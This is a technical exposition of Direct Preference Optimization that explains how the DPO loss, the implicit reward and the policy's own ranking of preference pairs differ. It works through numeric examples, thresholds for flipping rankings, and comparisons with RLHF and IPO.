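# Ranking accuracy in Direct Preference Optimization: the implicit reward, the trained model, and why wrong rankings are rarely reversed

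## The DPO loss and two ways to score an answer

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a shorter route to the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After ordinary fine-tuning, RLHF has two further stages: developers train a separate reward model to score answers, then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high scores. DPO skips both stages and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, with a simple classification loss. In the original experiments, this reduced quality little or not at all. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries of Reddit posts to the reference summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for an RLHF model.

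A model trained this way provides two scores for any answer. One is the probability of the answer under the model, which governs what the model writes. The other is the implicit reward, which measures how far training has raised or lowered that probability relative to a frozen reference model. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, and Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, found that the two scores often rank the same pair of answers in opposite orders.

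### Preference pairs

The training data are preference pairs. Each consists of a prompt $x$, an answer $y_w$ that a rater preferred, and an answer $y_l$ that the rater rejected. In the original recipe, both answers come from the model that training starts from, but people often reuse public datasets whose answers came from other models. Chen and colleagues note that most of these datasets either rely on a single rater or publish only the majority's choice. A pair therefore usually contains no information about whether the preference was nearly unanimous or almost evenly split.

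A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it, so the log-probability is a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, the reinforcement-learning term for the language model seen as a probability distribution over answers, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Each term in the sum is zero or negative, so log-probabilities of whole answers are large negative numbers, and longer answers tend to have lower log-probabilities.

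Learning from comparisons also takes an assumption about how raters choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every answer a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer whose reward is higher by 1 has about a 73% chance. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, and the derivation of DPO depends on this.

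### From reward maximisation to the loss

RLHF looks for the policy that earns the highest average reward while staying close to the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the supervised fine-tuned model from which training starts:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The second term penalizes the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers that the policy generates. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues include the penalty because a learned reward is only accurate near the kind of text it was fitted on, and because an unconstrained policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

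This problem has an exact solution. Put the penalty inside the average, divide by $-\beta$, and the task becomes to minimise the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Now define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

and the quantity to minimise equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The last term does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the best policy is $\pi^*$: the reference model's probabilities, each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, then rescaled to sum to one.

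As a recipe for building a model the formula is of little use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. DPO runs it backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both and drops out of the Bradley-Terry difference. What remains contains only probabilities that a language model can compute. Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of the unknown $\pi^*$, and what is left of each answer's reward is its implicit reward, $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. The negative log-likelihood of the rater's choice is then the DPO loss for one pair:

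$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Training minimises the average DPO loss over the dataset. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, as long as the reference model gives every answer some probability, any reward function can be written in the form of the implicit reward after a shift that depends only on the prompt. This shift changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy, so the form isn't restrictive.

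An explicit reward model can start from the same language model as DPO and minimise the same Bradley-Terry loss on the same pairs. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that the two differ only in how they compute the score. The explicit model adds a linear layer that turns the network's internal representation of the prompt and answer into a score, without using a reference model.

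### Two margins

The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the loss into words: it falls when the preferred answer's shift away from the reference exceeds the rejected answer's shift. Regrouping the four log-probabilities makes the consequence easier to see. Define the policy margin and the reference margin as

$$M_\theta = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x), \qquad M_{\text{ref}} = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

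Then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(M_\theta - M_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

The code that Rafailov and colleagues published computes the loss in this order, subtracting the reference margin from the policy margin and then multiplying by $\beta$. The policy ranks the pair correctly when $M_\theta$ is above zero, but the loss compares $M_\theta$ with $M_{\text{ref}}$ instead of with zero. $M_{\text{ref}}$ differs from pair to pair and stays fixed throughout training.

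At the first step, the policy and the reference are the same model, so all implicit rewards are zero, as *From r to Q* (2024) points out. The loss on every pair is therefore $\log 2$, or about 0.693, whether the reference model ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin or gets it badly wrong.

All pairs also start with the same weight in the gradient. Each DPO update pushes up the log-probability of the preferred answer and pushes down that of the rejected one, with a weight proportional to $\sigma(-\beta(M_\theta - M_{\text{ref}}))$. Rafailov and colleagues correctly describe this weight as larger when the implicit reward orders the pair wrongly, but a wrong ordering by the policy itself does not increase it.

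### A worked pair

Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −60 and the rejected answer −50. After some training with $\beta = 0.1$, the policy gives them −58 and −52.

| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference log-probability | −60 | −50 | −10 |
| Policy log-probability | −58 | −52 | −6 |
| Implicit reward ($\beta = 0.1$) | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.4 |

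The loss is $-\log \sigma(0.4) = 0.513$, about a quarter below its starting value. The implicit reward now ranks the preferred answer above the rejected one, but the trained policy is still about 400 times ($e^{6}$) as likely to produce the rejected answer, down from about 22,000 times ($e^{10}$) for the reference model. The pair's weight in the gradient has already fallen from 0.50 to 0.40, so training pushes less strongly to correct the policy's ranking even though it is still wrong.

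Rafailov and colleagues write that the DPO update "increases the relative log probability of preferred to dispreferred responses". Chen and colleagues cite that sentence as the most prominent example of the expectation that preference training produces correct rankings. The sentence is true for this pair, since the relative log probability rises from −10 to −6, but the value is still negative, so the model still assigns a higher probability to the dispreferred response.

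The loss also does not measure how high or low the two log-probabilities are. Policy values of −70 and −64 would give the same margin of −6 and the same loss of 0.513, even though both answers would be far less likely than under the reference. *From r to Q* shows training runs in which the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected answers both fall while the gap between them widens, at least when supervised fine-tuning comes first. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual page for DPO in a widely used open-source training library, also warns that the margin typically grows because the rejected answer becomes less likely, not because the preferred answer becomes more likely.

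The size of the loss is not a reliable guide to the policy's ranking either. Rafailov and colleagues used $\beta = 0.5$ for summarisation instead of their default of 0.1. With that value, the log-probabilities in the table would give an implicit reward margin of 2.0 and a loss of 0.127, low enough to suggest that the model has learned the pair well, even though the policy would still favour the rejected answer 400 to 1.

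### Two accuracies, and the one in the training log

Each score gives a measure of accuracy. Chen and colleagues define ranking accuracy as the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one ($M_\theta \ge 0$). Implicit reward accuracy is the share in which the preferred answer has the higher implicit reward ($M_\theta > M_{\text{ref}}$).

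The mathematical guarantees for DPO concern implicit reward accuracy, which Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) call "contextual preference accuracy" in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*. They show that if a predictor can take any form, minimising DPO's logistic loss over the whole population of pairs also maximises this accuracy. They also state that ordering two answers correctly by implicit reward does not guarantee that the preferred answer is the more probable one.

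Implicit reward accuracy is also the measure that training software reports. Hugging Face's library logs it as "rewards/accuracies", alongside the average implicit reward margin. The library also logs average log-probabilities for preferred and rejected answers, but these averages don't show how many pairs are in the right order, and ranking accuracy is not among the listed metrics. Thinking Machines' *DPO guide*, written for the AI company's training service, calls implicit reward accuracy "accuracy". In its sample output at step 50, accuracy is 0.569, or 145 of 255 pairs, and the loss is 0.684. A newcomer could easily take that accuracy figure for the share of pairs that the model itself ranks correctly. Reporting ranking accuracy as well would take almost no extra computation, since every training step already computes the log-probabilities it needs.

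At the start of a run, every pair is a tie in implicit reward, so the initial implicit-reward accuracy depends on how ties are counted. Razin et al. and Wills et al. give half credit for a tie, which makes it 50%. Under Hugging Face's definition, which counts only strictly higher rewards, it would be 0%. Ranking accuracy at that point equals the reference model's. A rise in logged accuracy from 50% to 70% therefore measures change since the start and gives very little information about the policy's current ranking accuracy.

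Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy the more important of the two in practice, because people sample text from the policy, not from the ratio of policy to reference. They do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of a model's quality. A model could rank a fixed set of answers perfectly and still write badly.

### Dividing by length

Ranking accuracy has a weakness of its own, which is length. Every extra token lowers the summed log-probability, and preferred answers are usually the longer ones, so a model can fail the ranking test on length alone. The common remedy is length normalisation, which replaces the sum by the average log-probability per token:

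$$\frac{1}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

If the preferred answer in the worked pair had 58 tokens and the rejected one 40, their average log-probabilities per token would be −1.0 and −1.3 under the policy, and about −1.03 and −1.25 under the reference model. Both models would then rank the preferred answer higher. If the answers were equally long, normalisation would not change the ranking.

Researchers disagree about which version is right. Meng and colleagues argue that the average is close to the quantity that guides generation, citing its use in beam search, a decoding method that keeps several candidate answers and ranks them. Chen and colleagues object that nobody knows how to sample from a length-normalised distribution, so a ranking under it may mean little in practice. Their objection seems correct for ordinary sampling, because the probability that a model produces a particular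 answer is the product of its token probabilities, with no division by length. The average is still fairer for comparing a short answer with a long one, and Chen and colleagues report both versions. Length affects the implicit reward less, because the reference model's log-probability for a long answer is also low, and subtracting it removes part of the effect.

### Four combinations

Each of the two scores can rank a pair correctly or incorrectly, so a pair can be in one of four states. The examples below use summed log-probabilities and $\beta = 0.1$, with the preferred answer first.

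| Implicit reward | Policy ranking | Condition | Reference → policy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | $M_\theta$ above both $M_{\text{ref}}$ and 0 | −60, −50 → −54, −56 | 0.263 |
| Right | Wrong | $M_{\text{ref}} < M_\theta < 0$ | −60, −50 → −58, −52 | 0.513 |
| Wrong | Right | $0 < M_\theta < M_{\text{ref}}$ | −50, −60 → −52, −58 | 0.913 |
| Wrong | Wrong | $M_\theta$ below both $M_{\text{ref}}$ and 0 | −60, −50 → −61, −49 | 0.798 |

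The third row has the highest loss of the four, although its policy is 400 times as likely to write the preferred answer as the rejected one. The loss depends only on how much training has changed this ratio from the reference model's, and here training has lowered it from an even higher value.

The conditions also show that the implicit reward can be right while the policy is wrong, as in the running example, only if the reference margin is negative. A negative margin means that the reference model already gave the rejected answer a higher probability than the preferred one. If the reference model ranks a pair correctly, any loss below 0.693 guarantees that the policy does too. Chen and colleagues prove a version of this result with a threshold of 0.6 and call it a sanity check. They also call it "somewhat moot", because real reference models rank so many pairs incorrectly.

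The mixed state is common. Meng and colleagues compared the two scores for a DPO model on its own training data, using average log-probabilities for the policy, and found that almost half of the pairs with a correct implicit reward had the wrong policy ranking. Chen and colleagues found that most of the released models they tested had ranking accuracies below 60%, and that DPO corrected few of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Those pairs began with a negative reference margin, and a large enough rise in the policy margin would have corrected them. The loss kept falling during training, so the policy margins were rising on the whole, but for these pairs they seldom rose past zero.

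## Theory: how far the KL penalty lets a preference move

A pair is misranked if the reference model gives the rejected answer a higher probability than the preferred one. Even perfect training would leave some of these pairs misranked, because the KL penalty penalizes every move away from the reference model, and raters' preference for an answer may be too weak to outweigh the penalty for ranking it first. For any one pair, the size of the justified move depends on β and the share of raters who prefer the answer.

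### The optimal shift

The formula for the best policy, $\pi^*$, also gives the optimal policy margin. Taking its logarithm for both answers and subtracting cancels $Z(x)$ and leaves

$$M^* = M_{\text{ref}} + \frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

Now let $\alpha$ be the share of raters who prefer $y_w$, counting everyone who might have rated the pair and not only the few who did. The Bradley-Terry model sets $\alpha = \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. Inverting the sigmoid turns the reward difference into the log-odds of $\alpha$:

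$$M^* = M_{\text{ref}} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

Chen and colleagues state this as a theorem about probability ratios and note that it also follows from earlier work. The second term, the shift, is the amount by which an ideal policy's margin differs from the reference margin.

The DPO loss has the same optimum. Suppose that many raters label the pair, so that a share $\alpha$ of the labels favours $y_w$ and the rest favours $y_l$. Writing $u = \beta(M_\theta - M_{\text{ref}})$ for the difference in implicit reward, the average loss is

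$$-\alpha \log \sigma(u) - (1-\alpha)\log\sigma(-u)$$

Its derivative with respect to $u$ is $\sigma(u) - \alpha$, which is zero when $\sigma(u) = \alpha$. Solving for $M_\theta$ gives the formula above. Without the minority's labels, nothing in the loss would stop the margin from growing.

The theorem assumes that the data contain the true share of raters who prefer each response, that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the network is flexible enough to reach the optimum for the pair, and that training reaches it. Real training doesn't fully meet these conditions, so the formula describes a target and does not predict where a run will end.

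The ideal policy's probability ratio between the two answers equals the reference model's ratio times the raters' odds raised to the power $1/\beta$. Suppose the reference model finds both answers equally likely and 75% of raters prefer the first, which gives odds of 3 to 1. If β is 1, the ideal policy writes the first answer three times as often as the second. If β is 0.1, it writes the first answer $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, times as often.

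### When a ranking flips

A flip is a change in which answer of a pair the policy finds more probable, compared with the reference model. For a misranked pair, the optimal policy flips the ranking if the shift is larger than the reference model's deficit:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} > -M_{\text{ref}}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \alpha > \sigma(-\beta M_{\text{ref}})$$

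The pair from the worked example has a reference margin of −10. With β = 0.1, if 75% of raters prefer the first answer, the shift is 10.99 and the optimal policy margin is +0.99. The ranking flips, and the preferred answer becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the rejected one. If 70% prefer it, the shift is only 8.47 and the optimal margin is −1.53, so the rejected answer is still about 4.6 times as likely as the preferred one. The ranking flips only if more than 73.1% of raters prefer the first answer.

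| Share of raters preferring the answer | Shift at β = 0.01 | Shift at β = 0.1 | Shift at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 20.1 | 2.01 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 40.5 | 4.05 | 0.41 |
| 70% | 84.7 | 8.47 | 0.85 |
| 75% | 109.9 | 10.99 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 219.7 | 21.97 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 459.5 | 45.95 | 4.60 |
| **Agreement needed to flip a reference margin of −10** | 52.5% | 73.1% | 99.995% |

At β = 0.01, almost any majority is enough to flip this pair, while at β = 1 practically no majority is. At β = 0.5, the value Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, flipping it would take a majority of about 99.3%.

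The shift does not depend on the length of the answers, but the reference margin often does, because it is a difference between two sums over tokens. Long answers can therefore have much larger deficits than short ones, so the same level of agreement among raters may be enough to reverse the ranking of a short pair but not a long one.

Applying the flip condition to every pair gives what Chen and colleagues call idealised ranking accuracy, the accuracy that a perfectly optimised policy would have. For $N$ pairs it is

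$$\mathcal{R}^* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\!\left[M_{\text{ref},i} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i} > 0\right]$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Calculating it takes no training, only the reference model's log-probabilities and the rater shares. Chen and colleagues found that it is sometimes below 100%, by an amount that varies with β.

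Most datasets don't publish rater shares, so Chen and colleagues used a validation set from AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions and model answers, in which four people had voted on each pair of answers. A three-to-one vote gives $\alpha$ = 0.75. A unanimous vote would give an infinite shift, so they assigned the losing answer a share of 0.001 instead of zero, which makes the shift about 69 at β = 0.1.

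Four unanimous votes are weak evidence for a share that high. If the true share were 80%, all four raters would choose the preferred answer 41% of the time, and the correct shift would be 13.9. The method therefore probably overstates how far an ideal policy would move on unanimous pairs.

### When leaving a pair misranked is optimal

The objective can favour a wrong ranking, so a misranked pair is not always a failure of training. Suppose that the two answers in the running example were the only possible ones, that 70% of raters preferred the first, and that β was 0.1. The reference model would write the preferred answer about once in 22,000 attempts, and the 70% preference corresponds to a reward difference of 0.847.

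A policy that writes each answer half the time gains 0.424 in average reward over the reference model but incurs a KL penalty of 0.431, so it scores slightly worse than the reference model itself. The best policy writes the preferred answer about 18% of the time, which gains 0.151 in reward for a penalty of 0.132. That is far more often than the reference model's once in 22,000, but the rejected answer is still more likely.

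The optimiser has optimised the objective correctly here, so any objection to this outcome is an objection to β or the reference model. A ranking accuracy below 100% therefore doesn't by itself show that DPO has failed to optimise its objective. Showing that requires comparing the accuracy with the idealised accuracy for the same reference model, β and raters.

### Is DPO equivalent to RLHF only under a condition?

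DPO and RLHF are usually treated as two ways to reach the same solution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, calls them "two views of the same preference-to-policy problem". *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that they reach the same solution only if the reference model is good enough.

Their Assumption 3.1 is that the RLHF-optimal policy ranks every pair in the dataset correctly, so that $M^* > 0$. This requires $M_{\text{ref}} > -\Delta r/\beta$, where $\Delta r$ is the true reward difference. For pairs that the reference model misranks, this is the same as the flip condition. Their Theorem 3.5 states that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if the inequality holds for all the data, so a single pair misranked by the RLHF optimum would break the equivalence.

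At 70% agreement and β = 0.1, the running pair violates the assumption, since the RLHF optimum is a margin of −1.53, which leaves the pair misranked. The DPO loss, averaged over the labels of all raters, is lowest at exactly the same margin, where it is 0.611. It rises to 0.613 if the policy ranks the two answers equally, and to 0.651 at a margin of +5.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, prove that if some reward function minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, RLHF with that reward and DPO have the same optimal policy, even when raters' preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model. The proof does not depend on how the reference model ranks the pairs.

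Yang and colleagues reach a different conclusion because the two halves of their proof use different data. To show that the assumption is sufficient, they use the true preference probabilities, under which some raters choose $y_l$. To show that it is necessary, they take a pair that violates the assumption, raise its policy margin slightly above the RLHF optimum, and show that the DPO loss falls. Here they count only the loss for a label favouring $y_w$, as if every rater preferred it. That loss falls whenever the margin rises, so the same step would also work on a pair that satisfies the assumption.

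If either kind of data is used consistently, the assumption does not play the role that the theorem assigns to it. Whether or not the assumption holds, the DPO and RLHF optima coincide when the data give the true rater shares, and differ when each pair has one certain label and RLHF has the true, finite reward.

Yang and colleagues partly acknowledge this in an appendix that clarifies Assumption 3.1. They write that the algebra behind DPO holds whatever the sign of the RLHF optimum, and that only the equivalence of the two objectives needs the assumption. They reason that the DPO loss always decreases as the policy margin grows, so DPO's optimum is an infinite margin, while RLHF's may be negative. This corrects their main text, which says the substitution used to derive DPO is valid only if the RLHF optimum prefers the right answer. It also confirms that the argument relies on the labels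 being certain. At 75% agreement, the running pair satisfies Assumption 3.1, but its RLHF optimum is also finite, at 0.99.

When labels are certain, the assumption still separates pairs where the DPO and RLHF optima differ only in the size of the margin from pairs where they also differ in the ranking. But in the second group, DPO's optimum ranks the pair correctly and RLHF's does not, so the theorem can't explain why models trained with DPO keep wrong rankings.

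The comparison is also uneven because it gives RLHF the true reward but DPO only labels. To fit the same deterministic labels perfectly, a reward model would need infinite reward differences, so RLHF would have no finite optimum either.

Yang and colleagues use the term "undesirable solution space" for policies whose margin on a pair is above the reference margin but below zero. In this mixed state, the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly but the policy does not. At 70% agreement, the RLHF optimum for the running pair lies inside this space, so a policy can be there even if nothing went wrong. The paper's other explanation is that gradients weaken as the margin approaches zero. Both this explanation and the new loss the paper proposes concern the path of training.

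Their measurement of how often the assumption fails also needs care. They report violations in 45.5% of preference pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. The reference margins had a standard deviation of 46.69, while the average shift $\Delta r/\beta$ was only 0.20. That shift means an average reward difference of 0.02, which under the Bradley-Terry model corresponds to raters splitting 50.5% to 49.5%. The preferences would then be nearly random. More likely, the rewards behind this figure are on a smaller scale than Bradley-Terry log-odds.

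If so, most of the 45.5% are pairs that the reference model misranks. The paper's numbers support this. For a reference model that Yang and colleagues deliberately worsened by training it on rejected answers, 53.2% of the margins were negative and 52.9% of the pairs violated the assumption.

A more realistic shift would lower the rate, but it would still be substantial. If the original model's margins were normally distributed and 75% of raters agreed on every pair, the optimal policy would still rank about 37% of pairs incorrectly. This estimate is rough, but a shift of 11 is small compared with a standard deviation of nearly 47.

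### Certain labels and infinite margins

Most pairs have only one label, so the case of certain labels is the usual one. Chen and colleagues warn against confusing a single vote with a unanimous preference. If everyone prefers one answer, the optimal probability ratio is infinite, but a single vote is a poor estimate of $\alpha$ that needs more samples. The DPO loss is the same in both cases, so training on a single vote has the same optimum as training on a unanimous preference.

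This leads Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues to the opposite worry from Yang and colleagues. At $\alpha = 1$ the log-odds are infinite and remain so when divided by any β, so the optimal policy gives the rejected answer zero probability and the KL penalty has no effect on the result. They add that this can easily happen by chance. If 80% of raters prefer an answer, the correct shift at β = 0.1 is 13.9, but a handful of labels may all favour that answer, which makes the optimal shift on those labels infinite. With one label per pair the optimal shift is always infinite, and in a fifth of such cases it favours the less popular answer.

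They demonstrated the effect on a toy problem with three answers and no prompt. The dataset had one comparison for each pair of answers, and the first answer won both of its comparisons. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had converged to a policy that always chose the first answer, at every strength of the KL penalty they tried. They also point out that DPO drives the probability of an answer that never wins to zero. In a language-model dataset, a rejected answer that appears in only one pair never wins.

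Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF seems to suffer less from this because its reward model protects it. Perfectly fitting a preference that holds with probability 1 would require infinite rewards, but developers regularise reward models, and in practice these underfit. The rewards therefore stay finite, and the KL penalty can still limit how far the policy moves from the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

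A toy policy can set each probability freely, whereas a language model uses the same parameters for all its pairs. If the network cannot distinguish two pairs to which raters gave opposite labels, the conflict limits both margins, somewhat as a split among raters on a single pair would. The infinite optimum therefore matters most for a network that is large enough, and trained for long enough, to memorise individual pairs.

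### IPO's fixed target

The remedy that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose is identity preference optimisation (IPO). RLHF and DPO in effect maximise the log-odds of winning a comparison, which have no upper limit. IPO maximises the probability of winning, which cannot exceed 1. With $\tau$ for the coefficient of the KL penalty, the role β plays in DPO, the loss for one labelled pair is, up to a constant factor,

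$$\left(M_\theta - M_{\text{ref}} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

The IPO loss is zero when the policy margin exceeds the reference margin by exactly $1/(2\tau)$. A larger margin raises the loss, so the target is finite even when the label is certain. If there are two possible answers, the reference model gives them equal probability, and all raters prefer the same one, DPO's optimal policy always produces the preferred answer. IPO's optimal policy produces it 99.3% of the time at $\tau$ = 0.1 and 62% at $\tau$ = 1.

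With a finite target, pairs can again remain misranked. Chen and colleagues prove that if $M_{\text{ref}} < -1/(2\tau)$, a policy with zero IPO loss ranks the pair wrongly. For the running pair at $\tau$ = 0.1, the target shift is 5 and the target margin is −5, so a policy with zero loss still makes the rejected answer about 148 times as likely as the preferred one. Zero loss would reverse this ranking only if $\tau$ were below 0.05. Chen and colleagues suggest using either a target large enough to overcome the worst reference margin in the dataset or a separate target for each pair.

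IPO also moves the preference less than DPO when the data contain true rater shares. For two answers considered on their own, its optimal shift is $(\alpha - \tfrac{1}{2})/\tau$. With both coefficients at 0.1, the two methods compare as follows.

| Share of raters preferring the answer | DPO shift | IPO shift |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 2.01 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 10.99 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 21.97 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 45.95 | 4.9 |
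| 100% | no limit | 5.0 |

With more than two answers, IPO shifts each answer according to its average chance of beating the others. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the solution, which multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with this average, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Since the averages lie between 0 and 1, no margin can shift by more than $1/\tau$. At $\tau$ = 0.1 that limit is 10, so no set of rater opinions could make IPO's optimum reverse the ranking of the pair in the running example.

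They also prove that IPO preserves the raters' order of the answers whenever preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. The proof assumes a reference model that gives all answers equal probability. They note that for any other reference model, the result applies to each answer's increase over its reference probability. This guarantees the order of the implicit rewards, but the policy's own ranking may still be wrong.

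*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that the IPO loss, like the DPO loss, controls only the ratio between the probabilities of two answers, not the probability of either one. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, only two of which appear in the data. Infinitely many policies then minimize the loss, because any amount of probability can go to the third answer. The RLHF objective, by contrast, determines the probability of every answer. Full equivalence with RLHF therefore needs data that cover every answer the reference model might write, and no real dataset comes close. The margin formula still holds for the pairs in the data, but it doesn't determine what the policy does elsewhere.

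### The optimum and the stopping point

One worry is that the reference model keeps wrong rankings in place, and the other is that it has no hold on the policy at all. Both can be right, because the second describes the optimum for certain labels and the first describes policies that have not reached it. The running pair can end up at any of these margins:

| Case | Policy margin | Policy ranking |
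|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −10 | Wrong |
| DPO stopped partway, as in the worked example | −6 | Wrong |
| IPO optimum, one certain label, $\tau$ = 0.1 | −5 | Wrong |
| DPO or RLHF optimum, 70% agreement, β = 0.1 | −1.53 | Wrong |
| DPO or RLHF optimum, 75% agreement, β = 0.1 | +0.99 | Right |
| DPO optimum, one certain label, any β | no limit | Right |

If each pair has one label and the network is flexible enough to fit them all, DPO's optimum ranks every training pair as labelled. If a pair is still misranked at the end of such a run, training stopped before its margin crossed zero. Stopping early is usually deliberate, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention it as a standard way to limit overfitting. Chen and colleagues analysed the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which came at the end of the first of five epochs in most of their GPT-2 and Pythia runs. They conclude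 that training ends far from the theoretical optimum.

Whether stopping there is a mistake depends on how many raters agree with the label, which cannot be determined from a single label. If training leaves the running pair at a margin of −1.53, that margin is exactly right when 70% of raters agree. When 95% agree, it should have been about +19.

When the labels are true rater shares, β determines the margin at which the loss is lowest. No such margin exists when the labels are certain, and β instead determines how far the margin must move for the loss to fall by a given amount. To reduce the loss on a pair from 0.693 to 0.513, the policy margin must rise by 0.4 at β = 1, 4 at β = 0.1 and 40 at β = 0.01. Only the rise of 40 would flip a pair whose margin starts at −10.

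## Theory: how low the loss must fall before a ranking flips

On a misranked pair, the DPO loss can fall a long way before the policy ranks the answers correctly. Chen and colleagues derived the exact loss at which the ranking flips. The more strongly the reference model favours the rejected answer, the lower this threshold is, and the weaker the training signal from the pair has become by the time the loss reaches it.

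### The threshold

Let $c = -M_{\text{ref}}$ be the reference model's deficit on a pair, so that $c$ is 10 for the running example. Theorem 4.1 of Chen and colleagues states that the policy ranks the pair correctly if and only if

$$\mathcal{L} \le -\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

The proof starts by substituting $-c$ for $M_{\text{ref}}$, which turns the loss into $-\log \sigma(\beta(M_\theta + c))$. This loss falls as the policy margin $M_\theta$ rises. At $M_\theta = 0$, where the policy finds both answers equally likely, the loss is $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$, so the margin is positive exactly when the loss is below this value. Chen and colleagues' definition counts a tie as correct.

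| Deficit $c$ | Reference odds for the rejected answer | Loss at the flip, β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.688 | 0.644 | 0.313 |
| 10 | 22,000 to 1 | 0.644 | 0.313 | 0.000045 |
| 50 | 5 × 10²¹ to 1 | 0.474 | 0.0067 | 2 × 10⁻²² |

Every pair starts with a loss of 0.693. At β = 0.1, the loss must fall by 7% to flip the ranking of a pair with a deficit of 1, by 55% for a deficit of 10, and by 99% for a deficit of 50.

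Chen and colleagues conclude that even mild ranking errors in the reference model can make a correction virtually impossible. That is plainly too strong for a deficit of 1. It is more reasonable for long answers, because if both have 200 tokens, an average difference of only 0.25 per token adds up to a deficit of 50.

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the implicit reward assigns to the rater's choice. A policy trained on single labels flips a pair when this probability passes $\sigma(\beta c)$, which is 52.5%, 73.1% and 99.3% for the three deficits at β = 0.1. The ideal policy would flip the pair if the share of raters who agree with that choice exceeded the same threshold.

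If the reference model already ranks the pair correctly, $c$ is zero or negative and the threshold is at least $\log 2$, or 0.693. This implies Chen and colleagues' Proposition 2.6, which states that the policy ranks a pair correctly if the reference model does and the loss is at most 0.6. In their proof, a loss of at most 0.6 means that $\sigma(\beta(M_\theta - M_{\text{ref}}))$ is at least $e^{-0.6}$, or 0.549. Because this is above one half, the policy's margin is larger than the reference margin, which was not negative. Any loss bound below 0.693 would work in place of 0.6. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, with a reference margin of +10 and β = 0.1, the policy ranks the pair correctly as long as the loss is below 1.313.

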